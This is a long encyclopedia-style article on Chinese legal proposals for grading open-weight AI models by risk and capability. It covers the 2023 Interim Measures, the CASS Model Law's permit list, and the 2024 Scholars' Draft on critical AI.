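# Chinese proposals for tiered governance of open-source AI models by capability

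## Open models under current Chinese law

Tiered governance of open-source AI models means sorting the models into levels and giving each level its own duties. Ordinary models would face light rules, while the most capable would face assessment, licensing or a bar on release. The Chinese terms are 分级管理, "graded management", and 分级分类, "grading and classification". Between 2023 and 2026, Chinese legal and policy scholars proposed several such schemes for China, where companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish some of the world's most widely downloaded models. None of the schemes has legal force. Official safety frameworks, which government-backed bodies issue as guidance, also cover the subject but are not binding either. China's binding rules barely address open models.

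Models that Chinese texts call "open-source" (开源) are usually open-weight models. Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model responds to an input. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford brief on Chinese open models, uses the term for models whose weights anyone may download, use and modify; few developers also share their training data and code. People who use a model through the developer's app or API (a connection that lets other software send requests to the developer's servers) depend on the developer, who can filter answers, retrain the model or switch it off. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own machines, alter it and pass it on without the developer's involvement. The developer can't recall the copies or count them, since no central source records where they run. A rule meant to keep a dangerous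 model out of circulation therefore has to apply before the developer uploads the weights.

### What the Interim Measures require

The main binding text is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued with six other departments in July 2023. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023.

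Under Article 2, the Measures apply to the use of generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They do not apply to companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the public. This distinction matters because almost every duty in the Measures falls on a "provider", meaning an organisation or person that offers a service. Article 9 makes the provider responsible for output as a producer of online content. Article 7 requires it to use training data and foundation models (large general models on which other products are built) from lawful sources. Article 14 requires a provider that finds illegal content to stop the generation, correct the model by further training and report to the authorities.

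Article 17 sets out the two most important duties here. A provider whose service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment (安全评估) and file its algorithm with the regulator. Filing (备案) means submitting information for the regulator to record. On paper, it is a lighter requirement than a permit (许可), an official approval without which an activity is illegal. The Measures create no permit for AI models themselves, because Article 23 leaves permits to laws and administrative regulations, which rank above departmental rules.

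Under the technical document *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the assessment covers the safety of the training corpus, the model, and the provider's protective measures. It, too, addresses service providers. By 30 June 2026, 988 generative AI services had completed filing and another 598 applications or functions had completed registration, according to CAC figures in *Solutions for frontier AI safety*. The phrase "public opinion properties" evidently covers much more than news sites and social networks.

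An enforcement case in Shanghai suggests that filing can be only slightly lighter than a permit in practice, because regulators can take a chatbot offline if it has not gone through the procedure. The newsletter Geopolitechs (2025) reported that in June 2025 the city's internet regulator announced penalties against several AI services, the first that a Chinese regulator had made public against domestic firms under the Measures and related rules. Some had skipped the required security assessment. The regulator had already ordered the services offline until they complied, and it opened formal investigations when three companies put them back up without doing so.

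Article 3 of the Measures already commits the state to "tolerant and cautious graded management by category", and Article 16 requires departments to write rules by type and grade. But Article 17 distinguishes services only by whether they can sway public opinion, regardless of the model's capability. A weak chatbot with a large audience falls under the stricter rules, and a very strong model that no one offers to the public falls outside the Measures altogether.

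### The exemption for published weights

The Measures contain no clause on open source, so the treatment of open models follows from the limits of Article 2. The best-known statement of this point is an October 2025 paper in *Science* by Zhu Yue, an assistant professor of law at Tongji University in Shanghai, and colleagues. According to Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025), the paper describes a Chinese system with six pillars that includes exemptions for open source and research. Developers who release a model on GitHub or Hugging Face do not have to file, nor do those who use a model only for academic purposes.

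A Chinese laboratory that offers its language model through a public chatbot in China is a provider and must assess and file. It is also a provider if it sells access through an API, because the definition in Article 22 includes services offered through programmable interfaces. The wording is less clear on whether an API sold only to businesses counts as a service "to the public". If the laboratory only uploads the weights to Hugging Face, it has generated no content for anyone and, according to Zhu, has no duties to the regulator. If a start-up then downloads those weights and builds a public app in China, the start-up becomes the provider and takes on the duties. A hospital that runs the same weights for its own staff has no filing duty, and the Measures do not apply to a company in Brazil that runs them for Brazilian customers.

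Article 17 of the Measures applies to services, and Article 2 exempts development that stops short of providing one. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, a study of how Chinese models handle political questions, therefore overgeneralizes when it describes the Measures as requiring government approval of all Chinese language models before release. The description is closer to the truth for the big commercial developers, who tend to offer a public chatbot as well as weights and so have to go through the procedure for the chatbot, but nothing in the Measures ties that duty to the date or content of a weight upload.

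Zhu and colleagues "advocate for an open future of AI" and judge the Chinese system notably effective at encouraging open-source innovation while containing risk. Whether or not one shares that verdict, their description of the filing rule matches the text of the Measures. It is still a scholarly reading, and a regulator who wanted to bring model platforms under the Measures might start from Article 22, which also counts services provided through "other means".

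Developers who are exempt from filing can still be sued. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its first guidance to lower courts on AI disputes. The Chinese text, reproduced in Mondaq's *中国最高法发布《涉人工智能纠纷案件意见》* (2026), instructs judges dividing liability among developers, providers and users to consider how open and closed models differ in how far their risks spread and how far they can be controlled. A person who offers code modules free of charge and has disclosed their functions and safety risks may receive an appropriate exemption from liability. The guidance generally favours open developers, but it applies only after someone has been harmed and has sued, and a court cannot recall weights that have already been downloaded.

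### The AI law that has not arrived

National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes* (2026) notes that the court issued its guidance on the express premise that China has not yet enacted a dedicated AI law. In 2023 and 2024, the State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft AI law in its annual plan of bills to prepare for the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most statutes between the congress's annual sessions. In 2025 the State Council left the draft law out and wrote instead that it would "advance legislation for the sound development of AI". The Standing Committee's own plan that year asked the relevant departments to research and draft such legislation, with deliberation "as appropriate".

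Zhang Linghan, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, argued in *Legal Daily* in May 2025 that the change did not mean a loss of urgency. According to Geopolitechs, she said that bills regularly drop in and out of these plans. The Stamp Tax Law and the revision of the Company Law were not on the list every year, yet both passed. She read the broader phrase as making room for a set of laws, with a general AI law at the top and narrower ones on data, algorithms and particular sectors beneath it. Geopolitechs agreed that China was not giving up on regulation, but expected something less comprehensive than the European Union's AI Act.

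Her examples show that a bill can survive removal from the plan, but not that this one will, and the record of 2026 is mixed. In March the Standing Committee's annual report promised a law against cross-border corruption and "further research" on AI legislation, according to Cao and Jiang's *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (2026). The wording grew stronger in May, when the preface to the State Council's plan described "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence" as being "accelerated", in the translation in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). The 2025 phrase did not include "comprehensive". Vice Minister of Justice Wu Zeng repeated the promise at a press conference, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). Yet the plan names 14 draft laws for submission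 and more than two dozen others in preparation, from a telecommunications law to a pharmacist law, and no AI law appears in either list.

On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, repeated the promise, saying China would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported his remarks and noted that China still had no unified national AI statute. The Standing Committee closed its session three days later. It adopted the law against cross-border corruption and ratified an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Xinhua did not name an AI law among the measures.

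The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has a new Article 20 on AI. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes the article as a statement of what the government will do. A clause of that kind sets no requirements for developers to meet before uploading a model.

### Who writes expert drafts

The official bill has not been made public, but scholars have written their own. An expert draft (专家建议稿, or 学者建议稿 for a scholars' draft) is a complete bill that academics propose to the legislature. The state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences produced a model law with a list of AI activities that need a permit, and a group of scholars published a draft in 2024 with stricter duties for what it called critical AI. In October 2026, four institutes connected with law and legislation, including Zhejiang University's Guanghua Law School, published version 1.0 of the newest draft.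 Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said that this draft addresses companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and the burden on small firms.

Such a text is not binding, and the legislature need not discuss it. Government departments do most of the formal drafting, and the State Council's plan names those responsible for each bill it intends to submit. But scholars can still influence legislation. The 2026 plan names the China Law Society, the national association of legal scholars, and the Ministry of Justice as co-drafters of a regulation on supply-chain security. Deputies to the National People's Congress can also propose academic ideas. In 2025, Quan Heng, a deputy and the Party secretary of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, joined several others in proposing an AI law that would sort applications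 into four classes: prohibited, high-risk, subject to transparency duties, and low-risk. Scholars also argue their case in the official press, as Zhang did.

Not all Chinese experts want a general AI law soon. In a *Legal Daily* interview, republished in July in 李 (2026), *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议*, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences defended the current approach of making narrow rules first and passing a unified statute once conditions are ripe. He still wanted to move algorithm filing and security assessment from departmental rules into higher-ranking law. Until there is an official bill to compare with the drafts, how much these proposals will shape the eventual statute is guesswork.

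### Publication without review

The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and uploaded its full weights on 27 July. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser now at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed such a capable model to be released with open weights. American and British government evaluators, cited in Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, rated the recent top Chinese models well behind the best American ones at offensive hacking. They also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop code that exploits software flaws.

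On Zhu's reading, that upload needed no filing or security assessment. A public chatbot in China built on the same weights needs both. The chatbot's review might not have caught the hacking problem, since Article 4 of the Interim Measures mainly covers forbidden content (subversion, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity, false information) and individual rights, and only loosely addresses what a model enables a skilled user to do.

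Hangzhou, where DeepSeek has its headquarters, published a draft regulation on its AI industry in August 2026 with a separate chapter on open source. *首次将"开源开放"设为独立章节 杭州"AI新规"请你来提意见* (黄, 2026), a local news report, mostly describes measures to promote open source, including developer communities, a possible foundation, licences and compliance certificates. The draft also proposes a graded assessment of open-source security. It is open for comment until 27 August and, as a city regulation, would not bind a laboratory in Beijing. Nationally, a developer may still publish the weights of its strongest model without the review it would need to open a chatbot to the public.

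## The CASS model law and its permit list

In August 2023, the month the Interim Measures took effect, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) published a much stricter draft AI law. It would create a government list of AI products and services that nobody could develop or offer without a permit. CASS legal scholar Zhou Hui led the drafting group, which has since revised the text twice, keeping the permit list and adding favourable rules for open-source developers. Those rules do not make clear whether a developer who gives a model away would still need a permit.

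The draft is usually called the Model Artificial Intelligence Law, or Model Law, in English. Jamestown Foundation traces it to a CASS research project on AI ethics review and regulation, and notes that neither the Standing Committee nor the State Council asked for it. Version 2.0 followed on 16 April 2024. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reports that its drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation. Zhou, Cao and colleagues issued the multilingual edition of version 3.0, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, on 28 June 2025, listing 30 authors. A Chinese text was probably circulating by early April 2025, because MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) describes an updated proposal with a copyright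 rule that the earlier versions lacked.

### From application to permit

A negative list (负面清单) is an official list of things that are prohibited or need approval, and everything else is treated more lightly. China already uses one for foreign investment. Investors in sectors not on the list need no special approval. The Model Law uses a negative list for AI, but products not on the list still have to go through filing.

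DigiChina's English version of *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) sets out the procedure in Articles 23 to 32. Under Article 23, a national AI regulator leads the drafting of the list and revises it periodically, but is not required to consult companies or outside experts. Article 73 requires the regulator to publish the list at least six months before the law takes effect, and to publish later revisions "in a timely manner". Developers would therefore have at least six months to prepare for the first list but might get no warning of later additions.

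Article 24 forbids anyone to research, develop or provide a listed product or service without a permit, or to go beyond what the permit allows. A laboratory would therefore need a permit before it started training a listed model, even if it never shared the model with anyone outside. The Interim Measures apply only once somebody offers a service to the public.

Under Article 25, a permit applicant must be a legal person established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. It needs specialists in quality control, safety, human supervision and compliance, and sound systems for quality management, data security and ethics review. It also needs technical measures that keep the AI safe and controllable, an emergency plan, and adequate premises and funds. Individuals could not meet these conditions, nor could the informal groups of volunteers that run some open-source projects. A foreign company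 would have to set up a Chinese entity headed by a Chinese citizen.

Article 26 requires the applicant to submit proof that it meets the conditions above, along with technical documentation, daily summary records of its technical safeguards and a security assessment report. This is hard to reconcile with Article 24, since a laboratory cannot assess a model that it is not yet allowed to start building. Perhaps the report would cover the laboratory's plans or an earlier model, but the draft does not specify this.

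The review then runs to a timetable in Article 27:

1. Within 10 working days of receiving the application, the regulator checks whether the papers are in order. It may ask for corrections, and it treats the application as withdrawn if the applicant fails to supply them without good reason.
2. If the papers are complete, the regulator has 45 days from accepting the application to grant or refuse the permit. It must give written reasons for a refusal.
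3. If it cannot decide in that time, the head of the regulator may approve one extension of 10 days, and the regulator must tell the applicant why.

With complete papers, the whole review would take at most about ten weeks if the 45 and 10 days are calendar days, or thirteen if they are working days. A single wait of that length is tolerable for a company that spends many months on a model. Article 29 could be a larger burden. Under it, a permit covers a stated period and scope, and its holder must apply again when technical improvements, new uses or new groups of users change the risks. AI developers update their models often, and the article sets no threshold for how much a risk has to change, so companies might apply for every major update or never, depending on how cautious they are.

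Under Article 28, the regulator may suspend a permit after a major security incident, repeated incidents or repeated penalties, and may revoke it if the holder does not fix the problems. Articles 30 to 32 require the holder to display its permit number. They also allow anyone to report violations or ask the regulator to clarify doubts about a listed product.

Under Article 63, a developer without the required permit risks an order to stop and a fine of up to 4% of the previous year's revenue. The article refers to a breach of Article 32, which covers requests for clarification, apparently a numbering error for Article 24. A research laboratory with no revenue would face the order but, under that formula, no fine.

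### How a product gets on the list

Under Article 23, the regulator considers how important the AI is to economic and social development. It also considers how much harm would follow for national security, the public interest, the rights of individuals and organisations, or the economic order if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed, illegally obtained or misused the AI.

Neither criterion measures what a model can do. Article 23 doesn't mention benchmark scores, tests for dangerous abilities or amounts of computing power. A fairly simple system that balances a power grid could meet both criteria, because the grid is important and sabotage would do serious harm. A far more capable general model with few important users might not qualify. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* describes the Model Law as having a licensing mechanism for "high-risk AI activities".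 That description is fair if "risk" means the consequences of failure or misuse, but misleading if readers take it to mean the most capable models.

The regulator could still choose to list frontier models (those at or near the strongest that exist), since a more capable model can do more damage in the wrong hands. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, the AI safety organisation that arranged the English translation, wrote in DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* that the draft includes provisions to mitigate risks from increasingly advanced models, and he called the negative list its key regulatory tool. The list could serve that purpose, but Article 23 leaves the decision to the regulator, which would also comply by listing only medical devices and payment systems.

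A permit of this kind would also be hard to tie to measured capability, because Article 24 applies before development, when there is no model to test. A developer knows in advance how much computing power it plans to use and what product it intends to build, but can only estimate what abilities the model will have. A regulator who wanted to catch the strongest models before training would probably have to list them by computing power or intended use.

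The harm test also fits published weights badly. Most of the events in Article 23 are things outsiders do to a system its owner controls, namely attacking it, tampering with it or obtaining it illegally. Someone who downloads open weights has obtained them lawfully, and the licence normally lets them alter the model. Of the listed events, only illegal use covers the main worry about open weights, that someone will obtain a model lawfully and then use it to commit a crime.

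### Models off the list

Providers of products and services outside the list must file them with the authority. Under Article 44, a provider must submit its contact details, the product's name and form, its field of use, the types of algorithm in it, a safety self-assessment and a version of the filing for publication within 10 working days of offering the product or service. Under Article 45, the authority has 30 working days to record a complete submission and issue a number. A product could therefore be on the market for eight weeks before the authority issued its number. Shanghai's regulator, by contrast, has ordered AI services offline for skipping the security assessment that the Interim Measures require, so the Model Law would be less strict than current practice for most chatbots.

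The CASS model law could increase the regulatory burden on ordinary open-weight models. Article 71 defines a provider as anyone who offers AI commercially, or who offers AI services or technical support for them to the public, "regardless of whether it is for commercial purposes". A laboratory that uploads weights for anyone to use could easily fall under that definition, and would then have to file a model that it can now publish without notifying anyone. The law's definition of AI expressly includes models, though a lawyer might argue that uploading weights is not offering a service.

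Developers and providers of products that are not on the permit list have duties besides filing. Version 1.0 requires all developers and providers to test security before putting a product into use (Article 33), manage risks and keep the records for at least three years (Article 38), and carry out safety evaluations and ethics reviews where national rules require them (Articles 39 and 40). Providers must also audit their compliance at least every two years (Article 46).

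Article 43 adds duties for developers of foundation models, whether or not their models are on the list. Such a developer must:

- run a security risk management system that prevents, monitors and handles risks promptly;
- manage the model and its data under proper systems;
- write fair and open rules of use for the companies that build on the model, and not abuse a dominant market position;
- help those companies meet their own duties;
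- act against companies that seriously break the law, for example by cutting off service;
- set up an independent supervisory body, composed mainly of outsiders, and publish a social responsibility report every year.

An open-weight developer could meet several of these. A licence can serve as rules of use, and documentation can help downstream companies comply. But the developer cannot cut off service once a company runs the weights on its own machines. Article 43 lists cutting off service only as an example of a necessary measure, so a public warning or withdrawal of the licence might be enough.

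Version 3.0 defines a foundation model, which Version 1.0 does not. Under Article 90, it is a general-purpose model that supports a wide range of downstream services and was trained with computing power above a certain scale. The national AI regulator would set the scale, in floating-point operations (the individual calculations a computer performs in training) and other measures, and update it regularly. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, a comparison of European, American and Chinese rules, calls this more flexible than writing a number into the statute. The scale is the closest the Model Law comes to a capability threshold, since models trained with more computing power tend to be stronger, but the definition determines who has foundation-model duties, not who needs a permit.

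### What versions 2.0 and 3.0 give open-source developers

Version 1.0 contains little on open source. Article 16 encourages universities, research institutes and companies to build open-source platforms and communities, in a paragraph that also covers data centres and computing markets. Version 2.0 introduced specific rules for open source. Kazeeva reports that version 3.0 kept these rules, changing only their article numbers, and added a definition of open-source AI and a copyright rule. Article numbers below are from version 3.0.

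| Article in 3.0 | Rule | First version |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | State support for open-source platforms, communities, projects and foundations | 2.0 |
| 21 | Developers of open-source foundation models may train on lawfully obtained copyrighted works without permission or payment, unless the rights holder has expressly refused | 3.0 |
| 25 | Encouragement for public bodies and state-owned companies to buy open-source AI that meets national standards | 2.0 |
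| 26 | Tax relief for open-source research and development | 2.0 |
| 63 and 68 | Official support for open-source communities, and compliance guidelines written for open-source developers | 2.0 |
| 83 | Reduced or no liability for open-source developers who meet certain conditions | 2.0 |
| 90(b) | Definition of open-source AI | 3.0 |

To count as open-source under Article 90(b), a developer must release an AI system to the general public under an open-source licence, with core elements such as the weights in accessible form. It must also provide training data, a full description of the parameters or safety documentation, "depending on the technical characteristics" of the system. The release must be open enough for people to reuse the technology easily, run it locally and modify it freely. Kazeeva points out that the draft does not say how much training data developers should disclose, or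 which technical characteristics determine what else they must provide. She still thinks it sensible to define openness by what it enables, because developers open their models to different degrees. A developer who publishes weights and a safety report but keeps its training data secret could probably qualify, and most leading Chinese open-weight models roughly follow that pattern.

Article 83 sets out two kinds of relief. Those who supply free and open-source code modules needed for AI development bear no legal liability if they clearly disclose the modules' functions and safety risks. To qualify for relief, the developer of a complete AI system must provide it on a free and open-source basis and show that it has set up a compliance and governance framework that meets national standards and taken the corresponding safety measures. Even then, its liability only "may be mitigated or waived".

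IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, describes the same two conditions in its account of version 2.0, and neither depends on the model's capability. Developers of a small translation model and of a model that can find software flaws would submit the same kind of evidence, and a court or regulator would decide how much relief each deserves. It could take capability into account if it interpreted "corresponding" safety measures to mean more protection for more dangerous models. Kazeeva notes that the draft doesn't specify how far liability may be reduced, how the reduction depends on the level of compliance, or what counts as "free and open-source". The missing definition would matter to a company that publishes a model's weights for free and sells access to the same model through an API.

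The rule on code modules closely resembles the one in the Supreme People's Court's September 2026 guidance, except that the court made the relief discretionary and Article 83 makes it automatic. The resemblance doesn't prove that the judges borrowed from the Model Law, but it suggests that this part of the draft is close to official thinking.

### Whether a free model needs a permit

Under version 1.0, a Chinese laboratory would need a permit to train a type of model on the regulator's list and publish the weights for free. Article 24 covers research and development as well as provision, so the obligation starts before the laboratory decides whether to publish. Article 71 includes free provision to the public, and no article exempts open-source projects.

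The open-source rules in later versions do not seem to remove the permit requirement. Article 83 reduces a developer's liability after something has gone wrong, whereas a permit determines whether the developer may act in the first place. None of the open-source articles that Kazeeva quotes lifts the requirement, and the drafters' own summaries describe both *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) and version 3.0 as built on licensing through a negative list. IAPP writes that the Model Law eases or waives "the responsibilities of open-source AI", which could suggest a wider exemption, but the details it gives all concern legal liability. At most, a developer could argue that "legal liability" in Article 83 includes administrative fines, so that a laboratory with good safety systems might be fined less for acting without a permit, though it would still have to stop the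 unpermitted activity.

Requiring permits for some open models, as the draft law would, would reverse the current position. On Kazeeva's reading of the *Science* paper by Zhu Yue and colleagues, the exemption for open-source AI now extends even to frontier models. A Zhu Yue, apparently the same scholar, is also listed as an author of version 3.0, which proposes a different system from the one the paper describes.

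The number of models affected depends on how the regulator words the list. Article 23 refers to "products and services". If the entries were uses, such as AI that controls trains or diagnoses patients, a developer could publish a general-purpose model without a permit, but a hospital supplier that adapted it for diagnosis would need one. If an entry named general models above some level of computing power, the original developer would need a permit, and so might everybody in China who retrained the model, because Article 71 counts training and optimising models as research and development. Read literally, the draft would require a student who adjusted a listed model on a home computer to have a permit for which no individual can qualify. The drafters surely did not intend that, and the regulator could write an exception into the list, but the draft itself contains none.

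The permit would at least be required before publication. Revoking it afterward under Article 28 would stop the developer's own work but not the use of copies already downloaded. Article 29 requires the holder to reapply when new uses or new users change the risks, but the developer of an open model may never learn of those uses or users.

Huang Li, another Chinese scholar, has proposed a negative list that would govern only publication, covering models whose weights no one may publish. Under the Model Law, a permit holder could still publish a model's weights unless the regulator used the permit's stated scope to forbid it.

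### Zhou Hui on open-source models

Zhou wrote separately about open models in 2024, in "Legal Governance of Open-Source Artificial Intelligence Models" in the *Journal of Shanghai Jiao Tong University*. Jamestown Foundation cites the article, alongside works by Zhang Huibin and Zhang Linghan, as one of several by experts who argue for tiered and classified regulation, in which open models would not all face the same rules. Jamestown does not report how many tiers Zhou wants, what would move a model from one to the next, or how he argues for them.

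The Model Law may indicate the kind of grading Zhou has in mind, though a text by 30 people is weak evidence of what one of them thinks. Its negative list grades AI by importance and potential harm, separating AI that needs a permit from AI that needs only filing. Article 83 grades liability by conduct, so an open-source developer who can prove good governance is less liable than one who cannot. Chen Bing, whose scheme Jamestown describes in the same article, would instead sort open-source technology into basic, frontier and security-related tiers. Jamestown's label covers both approaches, so it does not show that Zhou wants a threshold based on capability.

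### The burden on research

One objection to Article 24 is that it requires researchers to get permission before they know what they will find. Under the Model Law, a university group with a new idea for a listed type of system would need compliance staff, an ethics review system and an emergency plan, and would then have to wait for the regulator's approval before its first experiment. Large companies could meet these requirements more easily than universities or start-ups, and companies that already held permits would gain some protection from new competitors.

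Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), who are close to the project, make a milder version of the criticism. Their paper on China's evolving AI regulation contrasts the Model Law's "centralized, precautionary framework" with the "flexible, tiered system" of a rival bill from other Chinese scholars. All five authors' names appear to match names on the author list of version 3.0, so the description is unlikely to be hostile.

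The drafters respond that most AI would not need a permit. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), a law firm's note on version 2.0, explains that the draft clearly separates licensing for listed AI from registration for everything else, to avoid excessive compliance burdens that would affect what the industry expects of the law. IAPP also thinks the arrangement reduces the burden on early-stage technology. Version 1.0 softens the scheme further by telling the regulator to set up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which participants' liability is lower (Article 56), and to list minor offences that it will not punish (Article 55). The drafters' summary of version 3.0 mentions tax incentives and third-party evaluation systems for small and medium-sized companies.

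That is a good answer for a company whose product is off the list, but whether it satisfies a laboratory whose work is on it depends on how short the list is. The draft doesn't limit how long the list can be. The drafters could have met the objection more directly by requiring the permit only for provision, not research. A permit at the training stage has some use, because thieves can steal an unreleased model and staff can misuse it. But a check just before the upload would address the particular danger of open weights without requiring permission to experiment.

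The legislature has shown little interest in either version. Zhou Guangquan, vice chair of the National People's Congress's Constitution and Law Committee, told a forum in Beijing that China needed to regulate AI but had no immediate need for a comprehensive law, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025). He was also reluctant to draw on the EU AI Act's risk-based approach, which the Model Law broadly shares, according to IAPP's comparison. He spoke before the State Council's 2026 plan promised "comprehensive" legislation, so his remarks may no longer reflect official thinking. However, that plan does not mention a permit for AI.

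## The 2024 Scholars' Draft and critical AI

In the spring of 2024, while Zhou Hui's group at CASS was revising the Model Law, seven other academics published a rival bill, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2024). Its 96 articles would regulate AI without a permit list. Most AI would carry general duties, and a category called critical AI (关键人工智能) would carry heavier ones. Free open-source AI would fall outside the law altogether. A very large free open-source model would therefore be both critical because of its size and exempt because of its licence, and the draft has no rule for resolving the conflict.

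Zhang Linghan heads the list of drafters, who came from six universities and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. An institute at East China University of Political Science and Law posted the text on its WeChat account on 16 March 2024. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) as proposed and not enacted.

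Two months later, six of the seven drafters gave their reasons in *人工智能法:必要性与可行性* (2024) ("An AI Law: Necessity and Feasibility"), a symposium in Beihang University's social sciences journal. Zhou contributed an essay on the Model Law to the same issue.

### What makes AI critical

Article 50 lists four kinds of critical AI:

- AI applied to critical information infrastructure, the Chinese legal term for networks and systems, such as those in energy or finance, whose failure would do serious harm;
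- AI with a significant effect on personal rights such as life, freedom and dignity;
- foundation models that have reached "a certain level" of compute, parameters and scale of use;
- other cases that laws and administrative regulations add.

Infrastructure systems and AI that affects people's basic rights qualify as critical AI because of how people use them, while a foundation model qualifies because of its size, whatever its use. This makes the Scholars' Draft more relevant to general-purpose open models than the Model Law, whose permit list might or might not include them.

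The Scholars' Draft sets no figure for "a certain level", does not define "foundation model", and does not specify whether "compute" means the computing power used to train a model or to run it. In the English translation, "and" joins the three measures, so a model might have to be large on all of them to qualify. Scale of use is nearly impossible to measure for published weights, although it is easy to measure for a chatbot. When a laboratory first uploads a model, nobody outside the laboratory is using it, so its scale of use is close to zero. A platform such as Hugging Face can later count downloads, but one download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers.

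Zhang's symposium essay describes the category as foundation models that reach a certain level of *capability* (能力), whereas Article 50 refers to compute, parameters and use. Size is only a rough guide to capability, since a well-trained small model can outperform a larger, older one. Regulators following Zhang's summary would therefore have to test the model, rather than ask the developer for numbers as they would under Article 50 as written. Cheng Ying, the drafter from the industry ministry's institute, wanted the law to consider a model's technical capability, its number of users and the setting in which they use it. Cheng cited as an example the 2023 American executive order on AI, since revoked, and described its disclosure duties as applying only to models more capable than GPT-4.

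Article 77 is the only article of the draft that mentions capability directly. It requires developers of general-purpose AI to assess safety regularly according to risk and "system capabilities" and report the results. It also calls for value alignment, meaning techniques that make a system act in line with human values. General-purpose AI is defined as AI with broad cognitive abilities that people can apply in many fields. That definition would cover nearly every modern chatbot, so capability affects how thoroughly a developer must assess its model, but not which developers must do so.

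### Who decides

Under Article 62, the state identifies critical AI and announces the results "in a timely manner". Article 61 requires the authorities to grade AI by its importance to the economy and society and by the harm it could do, and to update the standards as technology, industries and uses change. The Model Law uses almost the same test for its permit list.

There would be no single AI regulator. Article 59 makes each department of the State Council responsible for AI in its own field, and Article 58 adds a national body to coordinate them. The health authorities would presumably decide on a diagnostic system, but it is unclear which department would send the notice for a general model used by hospitals, banks and schools. Cheng's essay acknowledges the problem, citing a British white paper's finding that general-purpose models fall within no single regulator's remit, and recommends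 leaving room for institutional reform. Zhou's essay defends a single authority as a way to avoid "nine dragons governing the waters", a Chinese idiom for overlapping regulators.

Article 50's vagueness was at least partly deliberate. Cheng and another drafter, Zheng Zhifeng, both use the phrase 宜粗不宜细, "better coarse than fine", for how they expect or want the law to be written. Zhang made a similar case in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (2024) ("What Kind of AI Law Does China Need?"), which calls for a law of general provisions that aims at development and that legislators improve step by step. A statute takes years to amend, so any number written into it in 2024 would soon have looked outdated.

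Zhou objected to this approach in the symposium. He wrote that unclear standards for classifying and grading AI would unsettle companies' plans and raise their compliance costs, which is why his group preferred a list of activities that need a permit. His concern is reasonable, because a laboratory planning a training run could not tell from Article 50 whether the result would be critical. But the uncertainty would burden it less than under the Model Law, because nobody would have to wait for approval, and the duty to register begins only when the authorities notify the company.

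Grading by harm has also drawn criticism. *中國人工智能立法* ("China's AI Legislation"), a 2026 essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, argues that lists of risks treat AI as uniform and overlook differences in what systems can do. By that standard, the Scholars' Draft is a compromise, because its general test is harm but its size criterion for foundation models is a rough substitute for capability.

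### What follows from designation

Most of the extra duties for critical AI apply to developers and providers alike, but two of the heaviest apply to providers alone.

| Article | Duty | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | Plan and build security protection together with the AI; prefer trustworthy equipment; set and audit rules for labelling data | Developers and providers (labelling: developers only) |
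| 52 | Set up a security management body and publish the contact details of the person responsible | Developers and providers |
| 53 | Register on a national platform within 7 working days of the notice of designation | Providers |
| 54 | Assess security risks at least once a year, fix any problems and report to the authorities | Developers and providers |
| 55 | Monitor risks, disclose them to users, and give users the means to supervise the AI | Developers and providers |
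| 56 | Keep an emergency plan, activate it after an incident and report | Developers and providers |
| 57 | Report a merger, division or dissolution and deal with the AI as the authorities require | Developers and providers |
| 85 | Pay damages for harm unless they can prove they were not at fault | Providers |

Registration under Article 53 is a filing, and the article gives the authority no power to refuse it. The authority has 30 working days to record the information or ask for more. Article 49 requires a permit only where another law or administrative regulation does. A company may do the yearly assessment itself or hire a third party, but Article 62 also has the state assess critical AI regularly, carry out random inspections and tests, and commission audits where necessary.

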